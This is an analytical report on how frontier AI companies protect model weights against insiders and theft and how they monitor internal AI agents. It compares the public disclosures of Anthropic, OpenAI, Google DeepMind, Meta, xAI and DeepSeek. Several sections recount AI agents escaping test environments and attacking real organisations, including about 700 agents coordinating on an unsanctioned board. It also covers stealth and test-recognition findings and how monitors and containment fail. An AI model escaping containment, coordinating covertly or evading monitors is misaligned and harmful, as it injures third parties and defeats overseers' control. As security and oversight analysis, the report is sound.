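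The next step would be an isolated network, and Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) tracks the company's progress towards one. In April 2026, Anthropic planned to finish an inventory of the necessary components, with a first estimate of costs and timelines, by 15 May. On 5 May it moved the deadline to 30 September so that staff could work on more general security improvements. It also wrote that early discussions had made it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, "when powerful AI may be developed".

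In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, updated on 19 October, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had built prototype environments and run workloads in them to measure the loss in productivity. It had prioritized other work over corresponding physical security. It planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future" and had begun putting the necessary controls into production. Anthropic has therefore partly built the isolated network, but it does not claim in the public roadmap to keep its main weights on one.

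The same update describes a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a particular set of weights. While developing it, Anthropic began cryptographically signing all internal token traffic, which revealed one rare and harmless fault. This protects against someone secretly altering or replacing a model but does little against someone who copies it.

Maginative reports that OpenAI also restricts outgoing traffic, uses private network links and has undisclosed detection controls. Keeping these controls secret makes sense because a thief who knew what triggered them could avoid detection, but it also prevents outsiders from judging them. Google DeepMind says security level 3 may include measures against unilateral access and data exfiltration, the unauthorised removal of data.

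### Attackers outside the claims

Anthropic says ASL-3 should protect the weights against most attackers, including criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. The standard does not cover states that specifically target the company, or about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can develop entirely new methods of attack.

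ASL-3 also excludes "sophisticated insiders". Anthropic defines these by access, not skill, as anyone who has persistent access to systems that process the weights or who can request temporary access. A "basic" insider has neither. ASL-3 therefore doesn't cover the employees best placed to steal the weights. Two-party control makes theft harder for them, but Anthropic doesn't claim that this is enough.

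This exclusion became broader shortly before Anthropic activated the standard. According to Anthropic's version history, the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" until 14 May 2025, when a revision extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a state had recruited them. Anthropic called the revision minor. Its significance depends on how many people have such access. Among readers who debated the policy online, some assumed 50 to 100 people, while one estimate reached 2,000 to 3,000.

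Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that, once AI can automate most AI research, developers make a strong argument that even malicious insiders with the highest access could not use the models to cause a catastrophe. The necessary controls would probably have to bind everyone, "up to and including the company's CEO". This would address cases where an executive orders a subordinate to approve a request. Anthropic makes this recommendation to the whole industry and does not commit to following it alone.

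Google DeepMind recommends security level 2+ for models that could seriously help with weapons, cyberattacks or large-scale manipulation. This level builds on RAND's SL2 by adding measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Examples include dedicated insider risk teams, identity checks for staff with sensitive access, and a response team on call at all hours. The company considers its existing background checks and access restrictions sufficient against insiders who might misuse a model.

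Google DeepMind does not aim for protection against leading states at this level. It argues that the people who would gain most from help with a chemical or biological weapon are unlikely to be capable of a serious theft. A state might want a model that is good at hacking, but Google DeepMind expects automated defence and social adaptation to limit the harm, and judges that higher security would probably hold back innovation too much. The argument about hacking is weaker if defenders need months to repair flaws that attackers can find in days with a stolen model.

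OpenAI wrote that its access controls reduce the risk of unauthorised internal access and of attackers taking over employee accounts. It did not claim in that statement that the controls protect against any particular class of attacker.

### AI agents at work inside the companies

In February 2026, Anthropic was using Claude Opus 4.6 for research, model training, security and safeguards, sometimes with no human operator. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) considers whether such a model could sabotage the company's work, copy itself out of the company's systems or keep running inside them without permission. Anthropic judged the overall risk of sabotage "very low but not negligible", based partly on tests of the model's behaviour and partly on internal monitoring.

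The monitoring included checks on proposed code changes and automatic offline review of how staff used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Offline review examines records after the agent has acted, so it cannot stop the action.

By 1 January 2027, Anthropic aims to have central records of all critical AI development work and to use AI to search them for security threats and for worrying behaviour by human and AI insiders. It calls this moving toward an "eyes on everything" state. Since this is still a goal, Anthropic presumably does not have complete coverage yet.

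OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists loss of control as one of four main kinds of systemic risk, along with cyberattacks, weapons and harmful manipulation. In August 2026, OpenAI expanded its monitoring of models' chains of thought, the intermediate text in which a model works through a problem. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes a system that tracks reasoning and tool use in real time. The system combines classifiers that examine a model's internal activity with automated investigators that work in several stages.

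OpenAI also expects AI models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. But this check could fail if the monitoring model shares a weakness with the model it monitors, much as two-person approval can fail when both approvers use the same type of workstation.

Under the framework it published in April 2026, Google DeepMind will periodically assess the risk from using a model internally once the model is capable enough to notice how the company is using it and to get around basic oversight. If the company finds the risk unacceptable, it will add safeguards such as chain-of-thought monitoring. The framework doesn't show how many Gemini agents the company was monitoring at the time of publication.

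### Changes to the promises in 2026

Anthropic changed the basis of its security promises in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the old approach as "if-then" commitments, under which a model that passed a certain capability level would require stricter safeguards, including protection against theft of its weights. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy also contained a commitment to pause development. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

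Existing protections change little, as Anthropic still promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 measures. Once AI can automate most AI research, Anthropic thinks developers would probably need security roughly equal to RAND's SL4, which should withstand routine operations by foreign intelligence services. However, it no longer promises to reach that level on its own. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

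Anthropic makes one exception. If it has, or is about to have, such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it would delay development as needed until it could make a strong argument that the risk was contained. Anthropic warns that it will often lack the information to tell whether this condition holds.

Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. It aims for a major hardening of its internal systems by 1 July 2027, but expects to complete only "a strong majority" of a list of improvements by then. If both dates hold, the models that most need protection could exist several months before the hardening is in place.

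Anthropic has also promised to report more. It now publishes risk reports every three to six months and must record noteworthy departures from the practices they describe. An outside organisation will check compliance about once a year, but only whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, which a company could do and still have weak security.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, raised its security standard for misuse risks in April 2026, when it added level 2+ to its framework. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* identifies this as one of the two main changes in that version. The company has revised the framework three times since May 2024, according to its *Frontier Safety*.

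The higher standard has two substantial exceptions. Google DeepMind may accept less than the recommended level if its security matches or exceeds that of other models with similar capabilities, or if it decides that the benefits of releasing the weights outweigh the risks. Under the first exception, weak security at a competitor could justify weaker security at Google DeepMind.

In August 2026, OpenAI was preparing a new version of its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. According to eWeek, it had also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, while it strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI's September post *Path to Astra* says the run restarted on 28 August. The pause delayed an important project, so it is better evidence of OpenAI's priorities than a written intention would be.

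### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, after escaping from a test of their hacking ability. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and coverage in Fortune.

OpenAI announced its findings on 21 July. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the company's restructuring, argues that the problem began two months earlier, when models in training learned to exploit their training environment. If that is right, OpenAI had much longer to recognise the danger.

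The scale of the activity makes the delay more worrying. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

OpenAI did not react until a week after the attack had ended. Timely response, one of the three factors in the earlier monitoring calculation, was therefore zero, and better coverage alone would not have changed the result.

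OpenAI then paused some use of its most advanced models in its research clusters, including runs in which they could execute code. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards for research environments had required substantial engineering work, at great cost and with delays to its research. These changes and the monitoring it expanded in August address the weaknesses that the attack exposed. This information comes from OpenAI's own account of its response.

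### Breaches during Anthropic's tests

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. Anadolu Agency reported that the models were Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, and that the misconfigured tests dated back to April. Harmful software from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems.

At least three months therefore passed between the earliest of these tests and the public disclosure. Anthropic may have noticed the problem sooner, since a company may investigate and warn the victims before publishing. The full delay still matters to outsiders, because they could not have learned from the public record before July that the tests had gone wrong.

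Anthropic stopped its external cybersecurity evaluations and, according to its 31 August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, also paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* reports that the company later restarted the evaluations with stronger isolation, real-time monitoring and stricter requirements for outside partners. The added real-time monitoring suggests that reviewing records afterwards had not been enough.

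The judgement in Anthropic's February risk report concerned an earlier model, Opus 4.6, and sabotage that would make a later catastrophe more likely, so these breaches do not directly refute it. But the judgement relied partly on monitoring, and the evaluations show that Anthropic's models could cause real damage outside the company while its staff or partners were testing them.

### Why approval rules for weights did not help

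These were failures of containment and monitoring. The models used the computers and tools available to them to reach systems they should not have reached. They did not need a copy of their own weights, so the attacks involved no request that an approver could have refused.

Limits on outgoing data might not have helped either, because the instructions for a cyberattack may take up only a few kilobytes. To contain an agent, a developer has to restrict which systems it can contact as well as how much data it can send.

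A second person could still have helped earlier. Anthropic's tests went wrong because they were misconfigured, and an independent reviewer might have noticed that a model could reach real organisations. Developers could require such a review before any test that combines hacking tasks with weakened safeguards, but it would work only if the reviewer understood the test environment well enough to find any mistakes.

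Outsiders can infer less from the incidents about how securely the companies store their weights. A developer may keep weights behind much stronger barriers than those around a test, and neither company's agents are known to have taken any. Still, agents that can leave one environment might reach another, and Google DeepMind expects its protections against theft to also help against a model that tries to copy itself out. For a developer that runs many capable agents, containing them is becoming part of protecting the weights.

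### Outside judgements of the level reached

The SL5 task force judges that current best practice falls short of SL5, so probably none of the three companies has reached it. Their security could be anywhere in a wide range below that level.

*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that because ASL-3 covers corporate espionage teams, Anthropic has committed itself to withstanding any such teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. These companies have far more resources than an ordinary criminal group. If this reading is correct, ASL-3 is much harder to meet than its exclusion of targeted state attacks suggests.

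Anthropic's 2025 report partly addresses this by requiring partners who run its models in their own environments to have equivalent controls, including access approvals, audit logs and protection against insiders. But those controls may be least effective against the partner's own management. The post's argument is based on the published standard, so its "probably" is appropriate, and it does not assign Anthropic a RAND level.

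Comparing the companies' claims with RAND's benchmarks gives a rough estimate of their security. By its own description, Anthropic was somewhere between SL2 and SL3 in 2025. Its two-party control, decoy files and limits on outgoing data go beyond SL2. Its security staff, at 5.2% of employees in May 2025, also meets RAND's 5% figure for SL3, although Anthropic included "security-adjacent roles" in the count. But SL3 security should withstand an insider with real access, and Anthropic's security claims exclude insiders who can reach its weights.

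Google DeepMind's recommended level 2+ falls in the same range by definition, although the company's actual security may be higher. Some of the measures OpenAI claims to have for approvals and outgoing traffic are typical of SL3, but its descriptions are too general to place the company on the scale. All these placements assume the companies' controls work as described.

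## What is publicly known about Meta, xAI and DeepSeek

Meta, xAI and DeepSeek differ in how much they disclose about their internal security, although commentators often group them as the frontier developers whose security is publicly unknown. Meta publishes a short account of its weight security with its new Muse models, xAI devotes three paragraphs of its safety framework to security, and DeepSeek has not published a safety framework.

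The same four questions apply to each company. Does access to the weights need a second person's approval? Does the company protect itself against insiders? Does it monitor the AI agents that work on its own systems? Has anyone from outside checked? An answer is "stated" if the company has publicly claimed the protection, "undisclosed" if no public source confirms it, and "contradicted" if a known event shows that a protection the company relied on or promised had failed.

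### Meta's closed models

For years, anyone could download Meta's best-known models, but Meta keeps Muse Spark, released in April 2026, on its own servers. *Life After Llama* describes it as Meta's first new model in a year, strong on some health and multimodal benchmarks but weaker at coding and agentic work. Meta's safety framework still includes open release as one of five forms of deployment, so the company has not ruled out publishing weights again.

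Meta kept the weights of its Llama models secret only until release, but it has to keep those of Muse Spark secret for as long as the model is worth stealing. Its risk assessment assumes that they will stay secret. According to Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, the company could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, would substantially help someone make or use chemical or biological weapons. It therefore rated the unprotected model "high risk", the middle of its three levels. After adding refusals and long-term monitoring of users, Meta judged the remaining risk "moderate or lower". In one biology test, the finished product refused or safely handled 98% of dangerous requests.

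The user monitoring would not cover a stolen copy, and a thief could remove the refusals through further training. When Meta plans an open release, its testers assume an adversary who can retrain the model. For a closed release, they assume one who can only send it requests. Meta assessed Muse Spark as a closed release and left out malicious retraining because it assumed users would not have the weights. That is reasonable for ordinary users, but the "moderate or lower" rating holds only while Meta keeps the weights secure.

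Meta also has to guard the "helpful-only" version of Muse Spark that its testers used. That version had no alignment training, so a thief would not have to train it to stop refusing requests.

### What Meta discloses about access to weights

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (second version, 7 April 2026) ties the security of a model's weights to the level of risk the model poses before safeguards are applied. At the "high" level, Meta promises heightened access controls and security protections to prevent theft or tampering. At "critical", the top level, the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk oversees the access controls, but Meta promises to prevent theft only "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". The "high" level has no such condition, so Meta's promise to prevent theft is weaker for the models whose theft would do the most harm.

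Muse Spark was at "high" before safeguards, and by Meta's own rules the heightened controls should have applied to it. Meta does not spell them out in the framework. In the Muse Spark report it describes five practices:

- It keeps a central inventory of model weights and their locations, and looks for copies that nobody has registered.
- It gives each checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training, a sensitivity score, and applies stricter controls to higher scores.
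- It limits access to the weights.
- A central team monitors continuously for unauthorised access, tampering or theft, and contains incidents.
- Intelligence staff study likely attackers.

Meta's list does not mention a second person's approval. The item on access, where such a rule would most naturally appear, refers only to "read/write preventive controls and layered defenses". These could include a two-person rule, or they could consist of logins and permissions that still let one authorised engineer copy the file. Meta has therefore not disclosed its answer to the first question.

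The inventory is informative because RAND advises companies to confine their weights to a few monitored systems, which requires knowing where every copy is. A search for stray copies is also one of RAND's benchmarks for SL2. Continuous monitoring for theft could belong to SL2 or SL3, depending on details that Meta leaves out. Meta also does not say how many people have access or which class of attacker the five practices should stop.

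Meta explains in its framework that at the critical level it would have to restrict access to the weights so tightly that active development could not continue, because development needs "broader team interaction with the model". This suggests that Meta's normal development involves more people than its own idea of strict access would allow. But researchers can interact with a model through a restricted interface, so the remark does not show how many of them could copy the weights.

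Meta has since published two more reports. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* covers a variant that runs several agents on one problem, for which Meta left the risk levels unchanged. The *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (9 July 2026) accompanied a more capable model that outside developers can build on. The success rate on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, rose from 65.4% for the first Muse Spark to 92.9%, and Meta could no longer rule out a "high" risk in cybersecurity.

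The July report's two sentences on weight security refer readers back to the five practices described in April. This is consistent with the framework, since the first Muse Spark had already reached the level that calls for heightened controls. But an outsider cannot tell from the report whether Meta strengthened its security when the model became more useful to hackers.

### Insiders and internal agents at Meta

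Meta says it has processes to ensure that the frontier models it releases have a baseline of controls against theft or tampering by "internal and external threat actors". It does not specify whether this baseline would stop an employee who can reach the weights. Anthropic claims less but is more precise, stating that its standard does not cover such employees.

The claim also refers to models that Meta releases, but Meta's most capable model may be unreleased. However, Meta counts internal deployment as a form of deployment elsewhere in the framework, so it may intend the baseline to cover internal models too.

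Meta has promised to include an overview of its practices against internal threats in each preparedness report. It is also developing a procedure for employees to report breaches of the framework confidentially or anonymously. Every report of a breach will ultimately reach the Chief AI Officer, the Director of Alignment and Risk, and an internal governance team. That would put an employee in a difficult position if either executive had ordered the breach.

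Meta has published more about how it tests AI agents than about how it monitors them. It counts a model disabling or evading its monitors as one form of losing control. It tests, for example, whether a model can pursue a hidden side task without doing noticeably worse at its main task, which the first Muse Spark struggled to do. Muse Spark 1.1 passed two of four stealth tests, up from one for its predecessor, and its score on a test of situational awareness (how well a model understands its own circumstances) rose from 29.3 to 55.1. Meta still rated the risk of losing control as "moderate or lower". If these abilities keep improving, Meta will be less able to rely on monitoring that a model might recognise.

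Meta plans to regularly assess the catastrophic risk from its own use of frontier models, based largely on monitoring and evaluations. It says it will give authorities a summary "as appropriate", which does not commit it to telling the public anything. It also expects to need new systems for analysing how its staff use models internally. Meta has not disclosed how many agents it monitors today or whether its staff could stop one in the middle of an action.

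Meta has not yet set a risk threshold for a model that copies its own weights out of the company by exploiting security flaws. It lists this among the scenarios that need more research before it can test for them rigorously.

### The test incident of August 2026

A Meta model reportedly left its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation. Meta was running the evaluation with Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models. According to the AI Incident Database's *Muse Spark 1.1* page, which dates the incident to 5 August 2026, a misconfiguration gave the model unintended internet access, and it exploited a vulnerability in a real third-party service. The database treats this account, including the identification of the model as Muse Spark 1.1, as reported, not established.

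Anthropic had disclosed similar breaches six days earlier, and containment failed at both companies. The Meta incident does not contradict Meta's five practices, because none of them concerns test environments. It is relevant to the question about agents, because a model under test is an agent on systems that the developer or its partner is supposed to control.

Meta's benchmark results had given little warning. In the July report, Muse Spark 1.1 succeeded in only 0.5% of attempts on a set of multi-stage attack scenarios, compared with 26% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It scored 0.8% on a test of writing working exploits. A model with a low average score can still find one weak service once it can reach the internet.

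Meta has made one promise that outsiders can check, which is to promptly update a preparedness report if something materially changes its risk assessment. It gives the example of a model being involved in a major incident, but Meta itself decides whether an incident is major.

### How much more Meta discloses than its reputation suggests

Outsiders have tested Meta's models, and Meta has published unflattering results. *Assessing Meta’s Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes Irregular's tests of the first Muse Spark on two sets of hacking tasks. Apollo Research, which evaluates models for deception, found that Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any model it had examined before. Meta put this finding on the first page of its report. Meta's follow-up found that recognising tests affected the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations.

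These outsiders examined what the model does, but no public source shows that anyone independent has tested whether an employee could take its weights. Meta says an internal governance team handles compliance with the framework, with oversight from its board of directors.

Meta therefore gives at least a partial answer on insiders and internal agents. Its account of weight monitoring is firmer than Google DeepMind's list of measures that a security level "may include", because Meta describes practices it says are in place. The account is much less detailed than that of Anthropic, which describes how an employee requests access and who approves it. Still, Meta's disclosures are much closer to Google DeepMind's than to those of a company with no framework.

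Meta now discloses more, but its rules have become stricter in some ways and looser in others. *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), Meta's announcement of 8 April, calls the new framework "more rigorous" than the old one. It is more rigorous in one respect, because a model now reaches the "high" level if it would substantially contribute to a catastrophe, whereas before it had to uniquely enable one. But the change log shows that the response at "critical" went from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and at "high" from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Meta can now continue in cases where it had promised to stop, provided it judges its safeguards, including weight security, sufficient.

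### xAI's claim about theft

xAI's boldest statement about theft is one sentence long. In the Risk Management Framework that it updated on 20 August 2025, xAI (2025) claimed that its information security was good enough to keep "a motivated non-state actor" from stealing its critical model information.

Read literally, xAI's claim goes further than Anthropic's. It excludes only states, so it covers criminal groups, rival companies and xAI's own employees. Anthropic's claim also excludes some non-state groups and Anthropic employees with access to the weights. xAI may not have meant its claim so broadly, since it did not define "non-state actors" or mention insiders in that section.

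The section also offers no evidence, such as a list of controls on the weights or an audit result. It addresses only one specific threat, distillation. xAI says it has measures against the large-scale extraction of its models' reasoning traces, which a competitor could use to reproduce the models' abilities cheaply. It cites DeepSeek's paper on R1 to show how effective distillation can be.

*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique on the discussion site LessWrong, calls the theft claim "not credible" and objects that xAI neither justifies it nor mentions any plans for future security. xAI did fail to justify the claim, but it is harder to establish whether the claim was false, because a company can have good security and describe it badly. By August 2025, though, outsiders had some discouraging evidence about how xAI controlled the actions of individual employees.

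### The unauthorised changes to Grok's instructions

A system prompt is a set of instructions that a developer gives a model before each conversation. In February 2025, users noticed an instruction in Grok's system prompt to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, wrote on X that an employee had made the change without asking anyone at the company to confirm it. xAI reversed the change.

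A more serious case followed on 14 May 2025, when Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X. xAI said that someone had modified the bot's prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time and had circumvented the code review process. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, add checks to stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

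According to Babuschkin, one employee acted in February without a second person's agreement. In May, someone bypassed an xAI rule that required review, which RAND's rule on sensitive code is meant to prevent. A review that one person can skip protects only against mistakes by people who follow the procedure. The May incident therefore shows that xAI's review process did not reliably constrain individual employees at that time.

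Weak controls on Grok's system prompt would not show that one employee could copy the model's weights. A company may reasonably guard a short text that staff revise often less closely than a file worth hundreds of millions of dollars. xAI may have had a strict two-person rule for weights all along.

Both changes affected what Grok told the public, so users could see that something was wrong. Copying Grok's weights would not change its answers, so xAI would have to detect the copying through its own monitoring. The team xAI promised in May was meant to catch incidents with Grok's answers that automated systems had missed, which is a different task from detecting copied weights.

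### xAI's framework of June 2026

xAI (2025) issued a new Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework at the end of December 2025, and xAI (2026) put a further version into effect on 30 June 2026. In the June version, the sentence about motivated non-state actors no longer appears in the section on security. xAI instead lists measures and standards, which makes the new text less impressive as a promise and more useful as a description.

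xAI's stated measures are encryption of the model weights, role-based access controls, and real-time monitoring to prevent unauthorised transfers. It also says it follows the principle of least privilege and reviews access regularly. It has promised to keep a documented "Security Goal", reviewed at least once a year, that names the attackers its protections are designed for, including sophisticated non-state actors, state-sponsored actors and insiders. xAI has now stated a position on insider protection, but it has promised only to document which attackers it designs against and has not claimed that it could stop them.

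None of the listed measures requires a second person to approve access to the weights. Encryption protects the weights from someone who steals a disk, but an employee whose role gives them access to the key can still decrypt them. As at OpenAI, role-based access may not require anyone to approve each use. xAI has therefore not disclosed whether access to its weights requires approval from more than one person.

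xAI says it based its security standards on NIST 800-171, a set of requirements for companies that handle sensitive US government information. It includes least privilege and separation of duties, but NIST placed dual authorisation for critical operations in a separate supplement, 800-172, which is meant to protect higher-value information against more capable attackers. A company could therefore comply fully with 800-171 and still let one authorised person copy a model. Outsiders would learn much more if xAI stated publicly that it also follows the supplement's dual authorisation requirement.

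xAI also refers to SOC 2 Type II evaluations, in which an outside auditor examines whether a company's controls worked over a period of time. This is a stated outside check, of the same general kind that Anthropic reports. xAI does not describe the scope of the audits or their results in the framework, so readers cannot tell whether the auditors looked at the systems that hold Grok's weights.

The June framework contains little about xAI's internal use of AI agents. The company tests agents in controlled sandboxes and monitors its models after deployment. It may also repeat its evaluations if integrating a model into its own systems materially increases the risk, which suggests it has considered internal use. It does not claim to record or review what agents do on those systems, so its answer to the third question is undisclosed.

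xAI also describes exact scenarios for losing control of a model as "speculative", and gives as an example the idea that a superintelligent system might escape its developers and wreak havoc on the public. Less than two weeks after the framework took effect, OpenAI's agents left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. That attack fell far short of xAI's example. But agents did get out of an environment through their hacking skills, and a developer can plan for that without believing in the extreme version.

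xAI's view of its models' hacking abilities has changed too. In August 2025, it cited outside assessments that placed them below a human professional. By June 2026, it was writing that frontier models in general could already give attackers meaningful help with writing exploits and carrying out campaigns. It also reserves the right to offer a model's full functions only to trusted parties. A thief with the weights would not be bound by that restriction, so by xAI's own account the protection of its weights matters more than it did a year earlier.

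Two further facts affect how far xAI's framework can be relied on. Drew, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, reported in autumn 2025 that xAI had not followed its own published policy when it released a coding model. This is a reason to want evidence that xAI does what it writes, although the report concerned a safety policy rather than the storage of weights. xAI had also become a subsidiary of SpaceX by May 2026, according to MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026). The number of insiders may have grown if SpaceX staff now administer some of xAI's systems, and xAI's protections may have improved if it has adopted the security practices of a company used to government contracts. The public record doesn't show whether either change has happened.

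### DeepSeek's open weights and closed company

DeepSeek has published the weights of its best-known models, so the questions about theft concern only those it has not released.

DeepSeek is not among the twelve developers with published safety policies that METR compared in 2025, a list that includes Meta and xAI. In December 2024, however, it was one of 17 Chinese companies that signed safety commitments organised by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China, an industry body with government backing. The signatories agreed to set up safety teams, test their models before release, protect their data and infrastructure, and be more open about their safety practices. These commitments are general. They do not include a two-person rule for weights, and they leave each company to decide what counts as adequate protection of its infrastructure.

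In January 2025, the cloud security company Wiz reported that anyone on the internet could access and take full control of a DeepSeek database without a password. The database held more than a million lines of logs, including users' chats and secret keys. DeepSeek closed off access soon after Wiz contacted the company.

This was a failure of basic security. RAND expects even an SL1 system to resist an amateur, and an amateur could have read this database. The exposure was inconsistent with the general commitment to protect infrastructure, at least for that system and that month. Wiz did not report finding model weights there or show that anyone else had copied the data. The exposed keys might have helped an attacker reach other systems, though to what extent is unknown. DeepSeek was growing extremely fast at the time, and a company can fix such problems quickly once it has the staff, so the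 incident is weak evidence about its security in late 2026.

Some press reporting suggests that DeepSeek controls its staff tightly. The Information reported in March 2025 that some employees had been told to hand in their passports so that they could not travel abroad freely. If the report is accurate, someone thought the staff's knowledge was worth protecting. But a travel restriction would not stop an employee from copying a file to a server abroad, and it does not show that the company monitors its internal systems. DeepSeek has not disclosed what technical protections, if any, it has against insiders.

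DeepSeek publishes its weights and many of its methods, so the secrets it has to protect are partly different from those of a closed developer. They are its unreleased models, the methods it has not yet published, and its training systems. Tampering with a model before release could affect everyone who downloads it, so multiparty control over changes to a finished model would be useful even if DeepSeek did not care who copied the model. DeepSeek has not disclosed whether it has such a control.

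There is also no public account of how DeepSeek uses AI agents in its own research, which systems they can reach or whether anyone reviews their actions. This question is just as important when a developer releases its weights, because agents can still misuse their access.

Outside tests of DeepSeek have focused on its models, which anyone can examine because the weights are public. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an evaluation of several of them in September 2025. It found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than those built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were processing. An attacker might exploit that weakness if DeepSeek used such agents internally. No published outside check, including this one, covers DeepSeek's offices, staff or servers.

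Outside reviewers would also have to consider the state. RAND counts a state's powers within its own country as an added difficulty. A two-person rule can stop a dishonest engineer, but if an authority orders the company to hand over an unreleased model, both approvers may have to comply.

### The four answers for each company

| Question | Meta | xAI | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second person's approval for weights | Undisclosed; Meta states only that it limits access | Undisclosed; xAI states encryption and role-based access | Undisclosed; matters mainly for unreleased models |
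| Protection against insiders | Stated as a baseline of controls, without details | Stated in 2026 as a design goal; an event in May 2025 contradicted the earlier review of prompt changes | Undisclosed; an event in January 2025 contradicted a general promise to protect infrastructure |
| Monitoring of internal AI agents | Stated as a plan; present coverage undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
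| Outside check of internal security | Undisclosed; published outside tests concern the models | Stated as SOC 2 Type II audits; scope and results undisclosed | Undisclosed; published outside tests concern the models |

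## What a company's silence does and does not show

Meta, xAI and DeepSeek have not said whether copying their model weights requires a second person's approval. How much this silence shows depends on how companies decide what to publish. It suggests that they probably have no such rule if a company with one would be expected to mention it, but not if a company with good security has little to gain from talking about it.

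### The inference, step by step

Written out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The company has not said that it has multiparty control.
2. If it had multiparty control, it would probably have said so.
3. If it did not have multiparty control, it would probably stay silent.
4. So it probably does not have multiparty control.

Showing that a company has said nothing about its internal security is harder than it looks, because the claim covers everything the company has ever made public. Wang, Huang and colleagues reviewed hundreds of company documents for *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) and still did not consider their collection exhaustive. They noted that companies often remove documents from their websites or bury important ones several layers deep. Someone who searches only in English could also miss a statement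 in Chinese, which matters for DeepSeek.

The third premise is fairly safe. A company without the control has no reason to publicize the gap, and a false claim could embarrass it later. Most of the dispute is therefore about the second premise, that a company with the control would disclose it.

### Why silence can be bad news

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom gave this premise a theoretical basis in separate papers in 1981. They considered a seller who knows a product's quality and can prove it to buyers. The seller may withhold the information but cannot lie.

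Suppose security could be scored from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely, and customers paid more for better security. At first, customers assume that a company that publishes nothing has the average score of 50. Every company above 50 can then charge more by publishing its score, so it does. Customers now realise that the silent companies all score below 50 and expect an average of 25 from them, which gives every company between 25 and 50 a reason to publish too. The process repeats until only the worst company has nothing to gain by publishing, and customers can treat silence as proof of the lowest security.

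The argument is powerful because it doesn't depend on a law or an investigator. Each company reveals its score to avoid being mistaken for one with a worse score. If the argument applied to frontier developers, Meta's silence about a second approver would be strong evidence that it doesn't have one.

### Reasons to keep good news private

The result depends on publishing having no downside. Suppose publishing harms a company as much as losing 10 points would. A company then publishes only if its score is more than 10 points above the score customers assume for silent companies. In equilibrium, every company below 20 stays silent, and customers correctly assume that these companies average 10. If the harm equals 30 points, every company below 60 stays silent, including some with better than average security. At 50 points or more, no company publishes and customers learn nothing from silence.

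One reason a company may stay silent about a security measure is that describing it could help attackers. At least one frontier developer, OpenAI, reportedly keeps some of its detection controls secret. Wang and colleagues accept that full openness about weight security could undermine it, but they also point out that at least one company had publicly disclosed something about each measure they looked for. A thief would learn little from hearing that a company requires two people to approve a copy of the weights, since RAND has publicly recommended that rule since 2024. Security is therefore a rather weak reason to hide that such a rule exists, though it is a good reason to withhold the details.

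A company may also stay silent about its security because lawyers have to check a published promise and critics can later hold the company to it. A company that applies multiparty control to most of its storage may prefer to say nothing until it covers the rest.

Grossman and Milgrom also assumed that buyers could verify what the seller disclosed, but customers cannot inspect a developer's approval system. A company with no approval system could publish the same statement as a company with an excellent one, so an honest company gains little from publishing it.

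Finally, customers have to care about security. Someone choosing a chatbot is unlikely to ask who can copy its weights, because their theft would mostly harm other people. If customers rewarded only a fifth of the difference in security, a 10-point loss from disclosing would be enough to keep every company in the example silent.

Some evidence suggests that demand affects disclosure. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores 13 AI companies on how much they disclose. The four that sell mainly to other businesses were considerably more open than the other nine, and they earned around five times as many points on average on questions about how they build their models. Business customers often send their suppliers questionnaires, which may explain the difference, although four companies are too few to rule out other causes.

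### How far silence should move an estimate

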